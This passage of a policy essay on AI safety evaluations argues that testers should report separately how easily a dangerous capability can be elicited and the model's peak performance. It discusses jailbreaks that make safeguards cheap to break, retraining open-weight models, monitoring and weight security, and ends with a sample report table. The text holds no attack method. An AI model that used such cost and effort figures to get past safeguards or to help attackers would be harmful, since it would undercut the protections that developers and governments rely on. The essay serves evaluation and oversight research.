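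The pair of results can also hide a change in peak performance. Google DeepMind's list of safeguards includes training a model to refuse and suppressing its capabilities so that it can't help even when it doesn't refuse. Successful suppression lowers the peak, while refusal training mainly raises the effort needed to reach it, but both produce a low score after safeguards. To distinguish them, testers would have to attack the safeguards with increasing effort and see whether performance recovers.

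### The case for separate figures

Attackers differ in resources, which is one reason to report ease and peak separately. McFadyen and colleagues want results at both small and large computing budgets for the same reason. Gekker and colleagues describe two threats that match this contrast. In one, AI helps experts build cyber weapons that previously only governments could produce. In the other, developers with no security background use AI to build automated attack tools.

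Peak performance matters most when the threat is a small number of expert groups, because they can search at length for the best result. Ease matters most when the threat is unskilled attackers, because it determines how many people can take part. Protecting a few valuable targets might be enough against the expert groups, but a large number of unskilled attackers could reach ordinary businesses that can't afford such protection. Readers can't tell from a single score which of these problems a model creates.

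Separate figures would also show what a developer's safeguards achieve. Most of the layers in Google DeepMind's plan against misuse make a dangerous capability harder to reach. Monitoring lets the developer detect an attacker and respond, so the attacker may have to start again. Restricting access to vetted users keeps most people out. Securing the weights prevents outsiders from retraining a closed model. None of these measures reduces what the model can do, so a developer could greatly improve all of them without changing the result of a test that bypasses them.

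If a developer reported only performance with safeguards on, a more capable model with better safeguards could look no more dangerous than its predecessor, even though the consequences of a leak or a successful jailbreak would be worse. A separate figure for peak performance would show that more now depended on the safeguards.

Google DeepMind also wants society to prepare, for example by using AI to strengthen defences, so that severe attacks still require considerable resources even when the attackers have AI. Measures of ease could show whether this preparation is working. If the cost of completing a realistic simulated attack fell from $10,000 to $100 while the simulated defences were updated to match those in use, the preparation would be failing, even if no model had achieved anything new.

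A high peak that is expensive to reach can also serve as an early warning. Meta comes close to this argument when it acknowledges that money may become less of a barrier, although Stelling and colleagues quote nothing from Meta about reporting ease. Costs on one of AISI's simulated networks fell by 61% from one model to its successor. If costs fell at that rate with every new model, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $1,500 after two releases and $230 after four. One pair of models can't establish such a trend, but threshold efforts recorded across successive models could. Developers and governments could then estimate how long they had to prepare before more people could afford the same attack.

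A model with a low peak that is easy to reach calls for a different response. The risk comes from how many people can already use it. The model won't become much more dangerous as elicitation gets easier, because more effort brings little improvement. Testers can distinguish this case from a peak that is hard to reach only if they report both the effort and whether performance was still rising.

### Objections and replies

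#### A new technique can make the figure obsolete

Measured ease of elicitation depends on the best method that testers know. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding or new kinds of attack can increase risk even if the model doesn't change. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, safeguards that took testers seven hours to break can be broken in minutes, so a precise figure could give false confidence.

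Peak performance has the same weakness, since a new technique can also raise the best known score. The effort testers needed is an upper limit on the least effort that would have worked, and the observed peak is a lower limit on the best performance the model can reach. Both figures tend to make a model look safer than it is, so dropping one wouldn't solve the problem.

Testers can reduce the risk that results go out of date by dating them, describing the general type of elicitation and repeating the test. Microsoft has committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to account for improvements such as retraining and new tools. Naver repeats its evaluations every three months or when performance has increased sixfold. Someone can copy a published jailbreak in far less than six months, so safeguards need more frequent tests than peak performance does.

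#### Safety decisions should rest on the worst case

Bowen and colleagues want results from tests both with and without safeguards. They want the tests without safeguards partly so that companies can prepare for the worst case. One could go further than they do and argue that only the worst case should count. If a model can help someone cause a catastrophe, the effort needed to get that help may seem irrelevant, and a figure showing that the effort is high might tempt a company to release the model anyway.

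The objection is persuasive for open-weight models, because attackers can keep trying for years and anyone who succeeds can share the modified model. A decision to release such a model should depend mainly on its peak performance after retraining.

The argument for reporting only worst-case performance is less persuasive for a closed model. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the service if attacks become easier, so the effort an attacker needs determines how much time the developer has to respond. "Worst case" is also undefined unless the evaluator specifies an actor and a budget, because every test stops at some level of effort. Gekker and colleagues point out that overly strict evaluations can restrict useful models without good reason, and that people may stop trusting the evaluations by the time a real danger appears.

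A company that reports ease of elicitation can still base its decisions on peak performance alone, and outsiders can then see what elicitation budget the company regarded as the worst case.

#### Figures for effort may help attackers

A developer could reasonably object that a table of threshold efforts would show attackers which model takes the least effort to misuse and how much effort to expect. The table might also encourage them to persist, since someone who has failed for five hours is more likely to continue after reading that experts succeeded in seven. Neither Bowen and colleagues nor McFadyen and colleagues raise this objection.

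The figures don't reveal the method, which is harder to find. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives estimated costs for jailbreaking leading models, so some of this information is already public. Companies could still publish only broad ranges, such as "more than $10,000", and give exact figures only to governments. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for capabilities in which, at a minimum, companies disclose whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance, and government institutes get access to the version without safeguards. Companies could also disclose whether attackers can reach a dangerous level within a stated budget.

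Broad ranges make it harder for independent researchers to notice gradual changes, and a company could hide a tenfold fall in cost within one range. Giving exact figures to a government institute reduces that risk only if the institute can check them.

#### Units do not compare

Effort is measured in different units on different tests, so to compare typical budgets, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens models had used when the models reached a published limit on time or rounds. On SWE-Bench Pro, the published limits ranged fivefold, from 50 to 250 rounds, but the corresponding token estimates ranged 34-fold, from 473,000 to 16 million. On TerminalBench, time limits ranged 20-fold, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, but the token estimates ranged only eightfold.

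No fixed conversion rate could produce both results. The number of tokens used per round depends on how much of its earlier work a model rereads, and the number used per minute depends on the hardware. Expert hours are even harder to convert, because a specialist can achieve in an hour something a beginner would not achieve in any amount of time.

This is a good reason not to combine every kind of effort into one score for ease, but testers can still report tokens, expert hours and training costs separately. Readers can then compare models on each measure. Reporting the monetary cost of each is also useful because attackers have to pay for most kinds of effort, but prices change, so a cost should always appear with its date and the original quantity.

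#### The extra testing is expensive

McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that testing over a wide range of budgets is expensive, although they consider it necessary. Gekker and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of evaluations and their quality. Similarly, a tester with limited money who pays for longer runs has less to spend on a wider variety of tasks.

Some of this information costs almost nothing extra, because testers can use one set of runs to plot performance at every token budget up to the limit they set. They pay more only if they raise that limit, and even at 50 million tokens per run, AISI's hacking tasks cost only a few thousand dollars per model.

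The objection is much stronger for expert attacks, retraining and trials with volunteers. One laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and repeating it with novices, students and experts could cost several times as much. A sensible compromise would be to publish the computing curve for every model and reserve the expensive measurements for models whose results approach a threshold. This could miss a model whose danger appears only after retraining, so testers should include at least a cheap retraining test for any model with open weights.

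#### Decisions need a clear answer

Separate figures for ease of elicitation and peak performance can rank two models in opposite orders. Gekker and colleagues emphasise that people use evaluations to make high-stakes decisions with clear-cut choices, such as whether to release a model. An official who learns that one model is easier to misuse and another has higher peak performance may not know which needs stricter rules.

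A company can settle this by attaching each figure to a different decision before the test. For example, it could require stronger safeguards if a novice can reach a dangerous level with $1,000, and stronger protection for the weights if an expert team can reach it with $1 million. Each rule has a yes or no answer. These amounts are invented, and choosing real ones would require judging how much risk is acceptable. Current thresholds already include that judgement, but it is hidden in words such as "meaningful" and "realistic".

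Gekker and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of risk that an evaluation might inform. *Absolute* risk is the total danger from a system, *marginal* risk is what the system adds to existing tools, and *residual* risk is what remains if nobody gets past the safeguards. Separate figures would help with the first two. Peak performance bears on absolute risk, while marginal risk also depends on whether AI makes an attack easier than the alternatives do. Neither figure describes residual risk as they define it, because their definition excludes attackers who get past the safeguards.

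### A minimal report

Six entries are enough to report ease and peak separately. The table gives them for two tests. The first is GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network with stronger security. The second is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for the group with access to AI. Both columns use a threshold of success in half of all cases. This threshold is only an illustration and was applied after the results were known. In practice, testers should choose several thresholds beforehand and explain why each matters.

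A report needs one such table for each kind of effort, since a capability may be hard to elicit by prompting but easy to elicit by retraining. The entry for the assumed user needs care when a model works alone, because someone still has to set up the software, choose the target and pay for the tokens. A test without human users doesn't show how much skill that takes.

| Entry | What to record | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Novices in the laboratory |
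|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and unit | The kind of effort, its unit and the amount allowed or used | Tokens per run; the median run used 73.1 million | Working time; 39 sessions of four hours |
| Threshold effort | The least effort that reaches a fixed level, or "not reached" | 73.1 million tokens for half of the runs to succeed | Not reached for half of the participants |
| Observed peak | The best result within that effort | 12 of 12 runs | 4 of 77 participants completed the core tasks |
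| Still rising? | Whether more effort was still improving the result at the end | No; every run had succeeded | Unclear; four completions are too few to tell |
| Safeguards | On, off or partly on | Off | Safety classifiers off |
| Assumed user | The skill and resources of the person using the model | None during the run | Novices with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience |
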